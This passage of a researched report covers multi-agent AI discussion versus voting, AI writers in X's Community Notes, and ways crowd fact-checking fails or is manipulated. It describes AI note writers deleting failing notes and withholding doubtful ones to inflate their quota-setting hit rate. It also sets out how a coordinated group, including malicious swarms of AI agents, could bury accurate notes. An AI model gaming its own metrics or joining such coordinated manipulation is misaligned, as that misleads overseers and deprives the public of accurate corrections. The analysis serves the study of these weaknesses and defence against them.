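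In the logic puzzles, a mixed team of strong models did slightly better than three copies of one strong model, and no change in procedure made a team of weak models perform well. This fits Carro and colleagues' finding that discussion helped diverse panels of AI judges but not panels of copies. The safest mix is probably models that are similarly accurate but make different errors, though a developer needs questions with known answers to identify such models.

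Giving copies of one model different roles is cheaper than using several models. When Choi and colleagues assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist, accuracy on medical questions was 84.2% with discussion and 82.4% with voting. On school mathematics, with roles such as mathematician and lawyer, voting reached 93.7% and discussion at most 89.0%.

### Protecting minority answers

Minority Sentinel, a system built by He and colleagues, is designed to detect when the outvoted model is right. It leaves the discussion unchanged and determines afterwards whether to overturn the vote. To do this, it uses a small program that combines many decision trees and takes 22 features of the discussion as input, such as whether the minority held its position, brought new arguments or found an error in the majority's reasoning.

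When the program overturned a majority, it was right 81.2% of the time. A language model asked to make the same decision recovered more correct minority answers, but it also overturned so many correct majorities that accuracy fell.

The possible improvement is limited. If the program found half of the 175 correct minority answers at that precision, it would make about 88 good reversals and 20 bad ones, a net gain of just under 4 points. The program also relies on a language model, GPT-4o, for eight of its features. The researchers chose the threshold for each benchmark to maximise the net gain on that same benchmark, so the gains they report on all six benchmarks are weaker evidence than they seem.

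To test how much protecting correct answers could help in principle, Choi and colleagues stopped any copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had answered correctly from changing its answer. This raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%, but it requires knowing the correct answer. As a substitute, they let copies keep an answer that matched the majority. Accuracy after two rounds of discussion rose from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% from a vote on the initial answers. Because this method protects majority answers, it mostly keeps the discussion from undoing the original vote.

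### Limiting what each model reads

If models conform because they see too many matching answers, showing them fewer might help. Choi and colleagues tried this by letting each copy of a model see only some of its peers' answers. After two rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 73.3% with this restriction and 73.8% when every copy saw all the others. Llama's was 69.9% with the restriction and 69.3% without it. The restriction saves computation but had no consistent effect on accuracy.

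In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) present DEAR, a system that measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are. In every round, a trained program uses this measure to choose which peers' answers each model reads. A second program adjusts how much randomness goes into each model's next answer. Both programs learn from whether the group's final answer is correct. The researchers report higher accuracy than other discussion methods, with fewer tokens. But similarity doesn't directly measure correctness, since three models can give similar reasons for the same mistake. The programs have to learn when agreement is a bad sign from questions with known answers, and what they learn may not hold for new kinds of questions.

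### Training models to weigh other answers

Most models learn to solve problems alone, which may leave them poorly prepared to judge someone else's solution. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, train directly for this skill. A model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, sees two of them, and then writes a new one. In one version, the two solutions give the model's two most common answers and appear in random order. Training rewards correct answers at both stages, so the model learns both to solve problems and to choose between conflicting solutions.

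The urn shows what such training could add. Suppose that besides the five balls for the answers it reads, a copy adds five more according to its own evaluation of the arguments, and four of these are correct on average. Its expected accuracy after one round is

(6 + 3 + 4) / (10 + 5 + 5) = 65%,

up from 60%. If its evaluation keeps the same advantage, the next two rounds add about 3.3 and 2.5 points. The gains shrink because each round adds the same number of balls to a fuller urn. Meanwhile the copies read more and more of the same material, so their errors become more alike and the final vote corrects fewer of them. This may be why discussions often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

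The researchers report that training made models more accurate both in discussion and when answering alone. Better solo answers would also improve a simple vote, so discussion is worth using only if it is more accurate than a vote among copies of the same trained model.

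## AI writers in Community Notes: design and field results

AI systems now write about half of the corrections that X displays through Community Notes, but only people rate them. This gives the AI's work an outside check that agent discussion lacks. X publishes the notes and ratings, so researchers can see how thousands of volunteers judge AI writers. AI writers clearly produce notes that people with different views approve of, but whether they do it better than human volunteers depends on which notes a researcher compares.

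### The 2025 proposal

Li and colleagues, some of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed letting people and AI systems submit notes to the same pool, with only people rating them. The ratings would also be used to train the AI writers through a method the researchers call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. A model would learn to predict how raters with different viewpoints would rate a note. Developers would then combine these predictions to estimate the score the bridging formula would give the note, and use that estimate as the training reward.

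An earlier design, Supernotes (2024), also used simulated raters, but to choose between notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a language model reads all the existing notes on a post and writes several new candidates. A second model then picks the one that a simulated jury of diverse raters would most likely find helpful. Contributors rated these notes significantly more helpful than the best human ones. However, the test used recruited participants rather than the live platform, and the method only works on posts that already have notes.

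Besides helpfulness hacking, Li and colleagues named three risks. Human writers might lose interest if AI notes dominate. AI notes might all take on the same bland, inoffensive style, so the researchers suggest rewarding unusual notes as well as popular ones. AI systems might also write more notes than volunteers can rate.

### Admission and quotas

X released tools for AI writers in July 2025. Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes* reported that the writers would start in a test mode and need approval before their notes could appear. Miller and colleagues report that X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September. A developer needs an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and is not already a Community Notes contributor.

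Before human raters see a new writer's notes, 50 of them must pass three automatic checks:

- **Links:** At least 95% of the notes must have links that work.
- **Abuse:** A classifier must find at least 98% of the notes free of harassment and abuse.
- **Relevance and tone:** A model called ClaimOpinion, trained on past ratings, scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

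These checks don't test whether a note is true, and they stop few writers. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 13 submitted fewer than 50 notes. Only 5 of the other 52 failed, all on ClaimOpinion.

After admission, a writer's results determine how many notes it may submit each day. X calculates a *hit rate*:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes counted.

"Not Helpful" is the status of a note that raters have rejected. Over a 14-day period, the count leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than 10 ratings, so a writer doesn't lose quota because few people saw a post. If *h* is the hit rate, the daily limit is

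50 + 3,000 × (*h* − 0.10) for hit rates from 10% to 15%, and

200 + 6,000 × (*h* − 0.15) for hit rates from 15% to 20%.

The last column of the table shows how many more Helpful than Not Helpful notes a writer would produce each day if it used its whole quota and kept the same hit rate.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus Not Helpful per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
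| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

An AI writer's daily note limit depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes rated Helpful minus the share rated Not Helpful. Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% allows ten times as many notes. Among human notes with a verdict or at least 10 ratings, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, so the hit rate is 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about 5 notes a day. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten notes with a verdict, its limit drops to 2 a day.

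The quota gives writers a strong reason to hold back notes that may not be rated Helpful. Suppose a writer submits 50 notes a day, of which 5 become Helpful and none Not Helpful. If it learns to recognise and withhold 25 of the other 45, its hit rate rises from 10% to 20% and its daily limit from 50 notes to 500. A separate rule slows this growth by capping the writer at five times its recent daily average. The quota could also steer writers away from divisive posts, where bridging is hardest.

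AI writers can also write notes only on posts from four feeds that X provides. These feeds contain posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or less directly, for example by asking the AI model Grok whether a post is true.

| Feed | What puts a post in it | Posts per day | Median age of post | Share of posts with Helpful human notes that it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests | 428 | 10 hours | 24% |
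| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10 hours | 53% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 9 hours | 70% |
| XXL | One indirect sign | 24,389 | 3 hours | 73% |

Every admitted writer can use the small feed. The next two feeds require at least 100 notes, a hit rate of 5% or more, and no more than 10% of notes rated Not Helpful. For the XXL feed, a writer's Helpful notes must also outnumber its Not Helpful ones by at least 100 over the past 90 days. The larger feeds let a writer respond sooner, but more of the posts in them don't need a note.

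### How the largest writer works

The largest AI writer, called the Community Writer, belongs to the team that runs Community Notes. It uses the same public interface as other AI writers and has to meet the same quotas. In June 2026 it processed the XXL feed as follows:

1. **Selecting:** A model predicted whether any note on a post would become Helpful, based on the post's content, its author's history and how users had reacted. It kept 116,649 of 682,889 posts, or 17%.
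2. **Drafting:** Two versions of Grok researched each post and could write up to three notes each, or decline to write one. ClaimOpinion chose the best note from each version. The writer produced drafts for about two thirds of the posts.
3. **Rejecting:** One model predicted whether raters would find a draft helpful. Another compared it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. If the post had images or video, a third checked them against screenshots of the cited pages. Only 12% of the posts with a draft, or 8,981, received a note.
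4. **Revising:** If a note had not become Helpful after one hour, and again after three, the writer could draft another. It submitted the new version only if it differed meaningfully from the first.
5. **Deleting:** The writer checked its notes' ratings every minute. It could delete a note after as few as three ratings if failure looked very likely.

946 posts received a Helpful note from the Community Writer, about one for every 720 posts in the feed. The first step saves a lot of work, but it also discards posts that deserve a note. The feed contained 73% of the posts on which people had written Helpful notes, and only 56% remained after selection.

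One of the two Grok versions had extra training on what raters had found helpful, which is close to what Li and colleagues proposed. Outside writers may not be able to do the same, because X's terms forbid developers from using its content to train foundation or frontier models.

Deleting a note saves volunteers' time, but it also protects the writer's record. The note still counts towards the writer's total but can no longer become Not Helpful. Suppose that 12 of a writer's 100 notes become Helpful and 6 are heading for Not Helpful. If the writer leaves those six in place, its hit rate is 6% and it may submit 22 notes a day. Deleting them before they get that status would raise its hit rate to 12% and its daily limit to 110. When Miller and colleagues compare writers, they allow for this by counting deleted notes as low quality, along with Not Helpful ones.

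### The platform team's results

From 2 to 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, while receiving 22% of ratings. It therefore had nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. Its Helpful notes also received 55% of the views, partly because they appeared early.

The team that produced these figures also runs Community Notes, sets the rules for AI writers and operates the largest one. However, an independent count by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, supports the main result. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

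Miller and colleagues' claim that AI notes add to human ones is harder to establish. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human notes. The team infers that on most posts with a Helpful AI note, human contributors saw the note and felt no need to write another. But some of them might have written one if the AI had not been first. When both the Community Writer and someone else wrote about a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. These figures don't show which posts people would have missed and which they would have reached later.

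A rough calculation suggests that AI notes both added to the total number of Helpful notes and displaced some written by people. The number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before AI writers joined, and September 2026. If people had been writing 100 Helpful notes a day, the new total would be 186. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of Helpful notes, as it did in June, it wrote about 97 of these, which leaves 89 for everyone else, including other AI writers. Helpful notes by people would then have fallen by at least 11%.

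AI writers may not have caused that fall. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month had already fallen 8.4% as the programme shrank in 2025, and AI notes were rare for most of that year. R Street Institute found that people wrote 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no sign that AI was displacing them. X could measure displacement directly by withholding AI notes from a random sample of posts and counting how many still receive a Helpful human note.

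### One AI writer on the same posts as people

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write the note. The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The researchers analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes.

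Human notes reached Helpful status more often than AI notes, 18.0% of the time compared with 13.1%. But the AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came before the AI's. Human notes also received more ratings, with a median of 51 compared with 22 for AI notes, and the platform's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When the researchers compared notes with similar exposure, the gap mostly disappeared.

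| Notes compared | AI notes that became Helpful | Human notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The last row is the fairest comparison of timing, but it includes only 405 notes, so the true difference could be about 8 points larger or smaller.

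Individual raters marked AI notes helpful more often than human notes. On average, raters in the political centre marked AI notes helpful 90% of the time and human notes 77% of the time. The figures were 80% and 68% among left-leaning raters, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes appeal to people across the political spectrum. In their statistical model, however, the advantage disappears among raters well to the right, with viewpoint scores above about 0.55.

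The advantage was also much smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters gave both notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. When the researchers compared the platform's scores and gave every post equal weight, the AI note scored higher in 46% of comparisons, which is not clearly different from half. On the same posts, this AI wrote notes about as well as the volunteers did, and perhaps slightly better.

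But the AI's strengths and weaknesses differed from those of the volunteers. Raters who liked a note at least somewhat praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes (58% versus 51%). Among ratings that found some fault, 37% of those for AI notes included the complaint that the note was not needed, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI often mistook jokes, satire or opinions for factual claims. R Street found the same weakness across AI writers. In one of its examples, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

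### Why the studies disagree

Published comparisons range from AI notes doing worse than human notes to AI notes succeeding twice as often. An early analysis, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), found that raters judged AI and human notes helpful about equally often. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI and human notes as part of a study of a newer feature.

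| Study | Notes | AI notes that became Helpful | Human notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJR | Rated notes, September to early November 2025 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer and people on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All ordinary notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

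The human figures explain much of the disagreement. Only 8.9% of all human notes in R Street's data became Helpful, compared with 18.0% of human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker's AI chose. The periods overlap, so the most likely reason for this roughly twofold difference is the choice of posts. AI writers pick from posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post, including little-seen posts and cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers mostly ignore. If other AI writers chose posts like those in Li and Bakker's study, the choice of posts could account for all of R Street's twofold gap.

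Differences in exposure, by contrast, make Li and Bakker's unadjusted figures understate the quality of the AI's notes, because the human notes usually came first.

Individual writers also differ widely from the average. Among notes that received a verdict, R Street found that each of the seven most productive AI accounts had more than 86% reach Helpful status, while two smaller ones had 32% and 46%. The human average was 68.5%. Some bots also did much better than others in CJR's data, which covered only eight accounts, so a few bots could have changed the overall result.

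Some people do far better than the human average, and AI writers' lead over the best volunteers is clearer in volume than in quality. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that 174 of the 1,143 notes by the most prolific AI writer, or 15%, had reached Helpful status by mid-November 2025. One human contributor had succeeded with 53 of 69 notes, or 77%.

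R Street also estimated that 6,193 of 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings for a verdict would become Helpful if volunteers rated them, because almost nine in ten AI notes with a verdict had done so. But many notes never get a verdict, even with plenty of ratings. Among Li and Bakker's AI notes with at least 30 ratings, 28% became Helpful, fewer than 1% became Not Helpful and the rest stayed undecided. At that rate, the extra ratings would produce about 2,000 Helpful notes, though the true figure could be higher because R Street had already removed notes whose support came mainly from one political side. R Street is a think tank that uses its findings to argue against European-style regulation of online content.

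The success rate of AI notes may also be falling as their number grows. In June 2026, the Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts across all its feeds, and its notes were rated Helpful on 9% of those posts. That is half the rate R Street found for AI notes in earlier months. The writer may have been taking on harder posts, or volunteers may have had too many notes to rate, as Li and colleagues feared. The rate may also be low because Miller and colleagues recorded the results on 30 June, when the newest notes had had little time to collect ratings.

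### Notes that people help to revise

In February 2026, X began testing *collaborative notes*, which an AI drafts and people help to improve, according to *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026). When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate it and can suggest changes in their own words. Grok then determines whether the suggestions justify a new version. The cycle can repeat until the note's status has stayed the same for two weeks.

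De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of these notes that X had published by 5 May, on 10,600 posts. The most common suggestions disputed a claim (40%), said whether the post needed a note (21%) or asked for more context (16%). Another 5% objected to the use of AI. Grok adopted 38% of criticisms of sources and 31% of suggestions about wording, but only 1% of value judgements. Almost half of the suggestions contained nothing checkable.

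The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. The largest gains followed suggestions that disputed a claim, questioned the need for a note or corrected its wording. De and colleagues take this as evidence that human feedback improves the notes. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of notes that Grok revised without suggestions. Low first scores may also rise by chance, because scores from a handful of ratings are unreliable. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so largely different groups of people rated the different versions.

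Despite the improvement, only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. If the 1.8% counts each version separately, at most about 3% of the posts received a Helpful collaborative note. Differences in exposure and the choice of posts again make these rates hard to compare. The median collaborative note had 5 raters across all its versions, while an ordinary note needs about 10 ratings to become Helpful. Three quarters of the posts had attracted no other note, perhaps because they were harder to check or fewer people cared about them.

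Each new version of a note also starts collecting ratings from zero. De and colleagues suggest carrying over some of the evidence from earlier versions. The platform could measure how much opinion shifted among people who rated both versions, then adjust the older ratings to match. They also suggest notifying earlier raters when a note changes, and making clear that contributors can rate a note without writing a suggestion.

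## Failure and manipulation in open fact-checking

Relying on volunteers to approve Community Notes protects readers only if they approve accurate notes more often than inaccurate ones. They do so on health topics, although many of the notes they approve cite sources that don't support the notes' claims. On divisive election claims, raters often leave accurate corrections unpublished, and a small organised group could deliberately keep such corrections from being published.

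### Approved notes that misread their sources

In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 30,791 English notes on health posts. Raters had reached a verdict on 3,713 of them. The team ran up to three checks on each of the 634 Not Helpful notes that had usable links, and on an equal number of Helpful ones. GPT-4.1 judged whether the cited sources were relevant to the post, then whether the note represented them faithfully. A smaller medical model, which the team had trained for the purpose, then judged whether the note would help a reader. A note that failed one check did not go on to the next.

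| Checks passed | Notes that volunteers rated Helpful | Notes that volunteers rated Not Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant sources | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| Relevant sources, faithfully represented | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| All three | 73.2% | 5.5% |

Approval is loosely correlated with faithful use of sources. A quarter of the approved notes failed one of the first two checks, and 44% of the rejected notes passed both.

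This seems to conflict with Allen and colleagues' finding that 97% of the COVID-19 and vaccine notes they examined were entirely accurate, but a note can be accurate and still cite a page that doesn't support it. For example, one post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. Volunteers approved a note that linked to a general article on heart disease, which didn't mention COVID-19 vaccines. The note may well have been right that the post was false, but readers could not have confirmed this from the link. The samples also differ, since Wu and colleagues included subjects such as diets and supplements, where good sources may be harder to find.

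Two human experts reviewed 89 approved notes that GPT-4.1 had marked as unfaithful. They attributed the errors to claims the source didn't support, misreadings and overgeneralisation. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy, but they didn't vary the writing style, so the raters may simply not have opened the links.

AI writers might make fewer of these mistakes. Notes by OpenAI's o3 passed all three checks on 81% of the posts, compared with 39% for the human notes. The model found its own sources, under the same limits on number and date as the human author. Three annotators compared 100 pairs of notes and preferred o3's in 87. Volunteers on X never rated o3's notes, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have approved them.

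A wrong note can also spread without approval. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a draft note claimed that an MSNBC clip of a large crowd in Boston was from 2017, although the clip showed a protest in October 2025. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that is no longer online.

### A false vote count in Los Angeles

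In June 2026, volunteers failed to publish any correction to a claim that was easy to check. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June, posts on X said that a batch of 24,000 votes contained none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger. Renée DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) traces the claim to the Associated Press's automated results feed. On the night of 3 June, the feed added votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass, and sixty seconds later for a second group, including Pratt. Pratt gained 21,870 votes and Bass 12,850, but someone had taken a screenshot between the updates.

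DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes corrected the claim, including 13 by AI writers, and eight defended it. X displayed none of the 60. The corrections had plenty of ratings, and a university dashboard that separates neglected notes from deadlocked ones classified nearly all of them as deadlocked.

DiResta blames party loyalty. This is an inference, since X doesn't record how raters vote. But weak evidence is an unlikely explanation, because the claim was contradicted by the county's records and by the US Attorney in Los Angeles, who works for the Trump administration's Justice Department.

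The scoring rule shows how little opposition it takes to block a note. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's public code on simulated ratings. They used a baseline of 0.17 and an average leniency of 0.25, which together reproduced the mix of ratings on the real platform. X's basic rule requires a quality score above 0.4, so the predicted rating from a typical rater must exceed

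0.17 + 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.82.

Suppose two camps of equal size rate a note and everyone in the first marks it helpful. The note is then shown only if the average rating in the second camp is above 0.64, so it stays hidden if just over a third of that camp marks it unhelpful and the rest mark it helpful. This rough calculation ignores errors in the program's estimates.

AI tools also made mistakes in Los Angeles. X's tool for collaborative notes checked the screenshot against what news sites had shown, found a match, and drafted a note that appeared to confirm the rumour. Grok at first labelled the result anomalous, with a caveat that the data might be incomplete, and rejected the claim only after corrections had appeared online. Some volunteers then cited Grok as their evidence. The consensus rule that hid 51 accurate notes also hid all of these inaccurate ones.

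### Missing notes before the midterms

Missing notes matter because visible ones seem to reduce the spread of false posts. Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job, and it’s failing* (2024) cites research in which people were 60% less likely to share a post that carried a note.

In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the coming US midterm elections. A day later, 13 had a Community Note and 176 (93.1%) had none, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). In a statement included in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, NewsGuard described the result as 93.1% of false claims, but the figure is a share of posts. NewsGuard was tracking 27 midterm claims, so a few widely copied ones could account for many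 of the 189 posts.

NewsGuard also began with claims it had already debunked, so the posts it counted are not a random sample of election falsehoods. The count combines posts for which nobody proposed a note with posts on which raters disagreed. Some posts may have been too recent to have a note yet, although a post about voting hours in Dallas had gone more than seven months without one.

Earlier counts found higher coverage in some cases. Fortune (2024) reported one such count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) studied false claims about two hurricanes.

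| Subject | Sample | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|---|
| Israel–Hamas war, October 2023 (NewsGuard) | 250 most-engaged posts promoting 10 false narratives | 32% |
| US election, 2024 (Center for Countering Digital Hate) | 283 misleading posts with an accurate note proposed | 26% |
| Hurricanes Helene and Milton, 2024 (ISD) | False claims with high engagement | 10% |
| Los Angeles vote count, June 2026 (DiResta) | 29 posts | 0% |
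| US midterms, October 2026 (NewsGuard) | 189 posts | 7% |

The groups chose their posts in different ways, so the table doesn't establish a decline. It does show that coverage of prominent political falsehoods was low both before and after AI writers joined. More AI drafts would not have solved this problem in the 2024 election sample, because someone had already written an accurate note for every post and raters still left about three quarters of the posts without a visible one.

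### What an election bot cannot find out

DiResta has since built an AI note writer for election rumours, and it has trouble finding facts as well as getting its notes approved. State and local government websites often block bots. An election official may explain an incident in a Facebook post that people can read but the bot often can't. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere.

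When a rumour is new, the evidence needed to check it may not be online yet. If a video seems to show a poll worker destroying ballots, somebody with access to the polling place has to establish what happened. On election day, the officials who could do so are busy running the election, which causes a delay that a better language model would not remove.

X's quotas can also push bots towards subjects on which people already agree, though the evidence here comes from only one bot. To protect its quota, DiResta's bot began to write about health as well as elections. Its notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, did well, but its notes saying that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer got a hostile reception.

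### How a small group can hide a note

The raters in Los Angeles may all have voted sincerely. A group that wanted to suppress accurate notes could exploit the same rule:

1. Its members join as ordinary volunteers and rate most notes honestly.
2. When an accurate note appears on a subject they care about, they all mark it as unhelpful.
3. The note's score falls below the threshold. To anyone else, this looks like ordinary disagreement.
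4. The filter for unreliable raters misses them. It removes people if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the final status of the notes, so someone who misrates one note in five can stay.

If the group grows large enough to determine the final status of many notes, the filter counts the group's ratings as correct and those of honest raters as errors.

Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters to measure how large such a group must be. Attackers making up about 20% of raters could hide all the helpful notes from one side of a divide, while notes from the other side appeared as usual. The rough calculation above gives a similar figure, because a note that all honest raters approve falls below 0.82 once 18% of its raters mark it unhelpful. When honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, attackers making up as few as 5% of raters could hide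 90% of the targeted notes. If attackers instead marked down every helpful note they saw, about 12% of raters could stop all helpful notes from appearing, even without coordination.

On a single note, these percentages can mean very few accounts. The median human note in Li and Bakker's study had 51 ratings, so 13 extra accounts would make up a fifth of its raters. The median AI note had 22 ratings, so six extra accounts would make up about the same share. But Truong and colleagues assigned raters to notes largely at random, so they didn't test an attack in which a whole group rates the same note.

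The researchers did not observe an attack on the real platform. Under their simulation's baseline conditions, at least 30% of helpful notes stayed hidden even when every rater was honest. In a smaller test in which all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, only 1.3% of helpful notes stayed hidden. The tests also differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that missing ratings are a major reason helpful notes stay hidden. More honest raters per note would probably help against both neglect and manipulation.

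A sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side could reveal a coordinated attack. But X would have to know which side each note favours, and Truong and colleagues found that its estimates of this can be poor. They suggest checking these estimates against an outside source and looking for raters who consistently undervalue notes that others approve.

### What AI-run accounts would change

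Such a group needs accounts that behave like ordinary volunteers for months, which takes people a lot of time. AI agents could do much of this work cheaply. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of agents that coordinate on their own, join online communities and create a false impression of consensus.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes malicious AI swarms from ordinary botnets (networks of automated accounts). The agents in a swarm keep partly stable identities or roles, act on shared information and adapt their behaviour to what happens. A hundred agents with different rating histories that vote together only on a few important notes would be much harder to detect than a hundred accounts that always vote together, which are fairly easy to find.

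AI-run accounts would also make it easier to publish a false note, which is harder than hiding a true one because of the bridging requirement. A swarm could give half its accounts a left-leaning history and the other half a right-leaning one, then have both halves approve the same note. Truong and colleagues tested only the suppression of notes. The warnings about swarms describe what agents could do, with no documented case in Community Notes.

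Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, considered these risks in March 2026. Meta had asked which countries to leave out when it expands its version of Community Notes beyond the United States. Meta requires contributors to have an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, and it admits them at random from a waiting list. Random admission slows attackers but doesn't screen anyone out, so if AI agents run 5% of the accounts on the list, they will run about 5% of those admitted.

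The Board also pointed out that a published note on Meta's platforms can still lose its status during a two-week period, which gives a coordinated group time to vote it down. Meta said it had found no coordinated manipulation so far, but the Board could not tell from the company's information whether its safeguards would be adequate. Meta doesn't plan to allow AI note writers, although people may use AI to draft notes they submit themselves.

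The Board advised Meta to leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks and countries in crisis or protracted conflict. It also warned that two rival majorities could approve a harmful note about a minority they both dislike, because their shared prejudice would look like agreement across a divide. According to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*, a group of South Asian organisations gave the Board evidence that this had happened on X in India.

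In its *Community Notes PAO*, which it updated in June 2026, Meta partly accepts the Board's recommendation. It promised to consider the criteria and report on its progress, but named no country it would exclude. The Straits Times reports that Meta began tests in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America in September.

The notes program that Meta is expanding started small. The Decoder reports that about 900 notes were published in the first six months in the United States. Over the same period, the work of professional fact-checkers allowed Meta to label about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. Counts of notes and labelled posts aren't directly comparable, but the difference in reach is still very large.

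### One company as platform and writer

X sets the rules for AI writers and also runs the largest one, a conflict of interest that Meta has so far avoided. X's owner, Elon Musk, also takes part in the disputes. He promoted accounts that spread the Los Angeles claim, and NewsGuard found that his own account had advanced four of the false midterm claims, none of which carried a note. This does not show that anyone at X has biased the system in his favour, since raters leave most political falsehoods without a note, whoever posts them.

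In X's defence, the scoring code is public, X's own note writer has the same quotas as its competitors, and people still decide which notes appear. The open code is a safeguard because it let Truong and colleagues look for weaknesses without X's permission. Meta and TikTok gave outside researchers no such access.

Equal quotas are a weaker answer, because outside developers may not be free to train on ratings as X did. Human raters also see only submitted notes, and X's AI writer discards most of its drafts before submission. The public data on submitted notes don't include those drafts, which an outside auditor would need to check whether the writer avoids certain accounts or subjects.

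Concentration also makes different checks more likely to share the same errors. Grok researches posts for X's writer, drafts collaborative notes and answers users who ask whether a post is true. If it gets a breaking story wrong, the note, Grok's answer and a volunteer who consults Grok may all be wrong in the same way. A rater could easily mistake these for three separate confirmations.

### When volunteers leave

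X's public data to June 2025 contain ratings from 1,153,498 people, but this total counts everyone, however long ago they took part, so it doesn't show how many were still active. Truong and colleagues found that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024.

AI writers can't have caused that fall, because X admitted the first one in September 2025. A likelier cause is that people lose interest when their notes never appear. The share of notes that became Helpful dropped from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. AI writers could now discourage people further by reaching posts first. DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis told the Oversight Board that writing and rating notes is unpaid "data labor" that benefits platforms. Many of the accounts that spread the Los Angeles rumour, however, earned money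 from their posts.

X can replace lost writers with AI, but its design depends on human raters. Losing raters would also make manipulation easier. If a coordinated group makes up 10 of the 100 people who regularly rate notes on a subject, and half of the other 90 leave, the group's share rises from 10% to 18%. That is close to the level at which Truong and colleagues' simulated attackers could hide every note they targeted.

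## AI reviewers in scientific peer review

Scientific conferences depend on volunteers to review papers, and AI conferences need far more of them than they used to. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that AAAI, a major AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Its organisers had to recruit over 28,000 people to review the papers and oversee the reviewing. AI can take on some of this work, but it can also add to it by writing papers faster than people can check them.

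### What reviewers check

In peer review, a few researchers read a manuscript and judge whether its methods support its claims, whether the work is new and whether it matters. At AI conferences, a senior researcher called an area chair weighs their reviews and helps decide whether to accept the paper.

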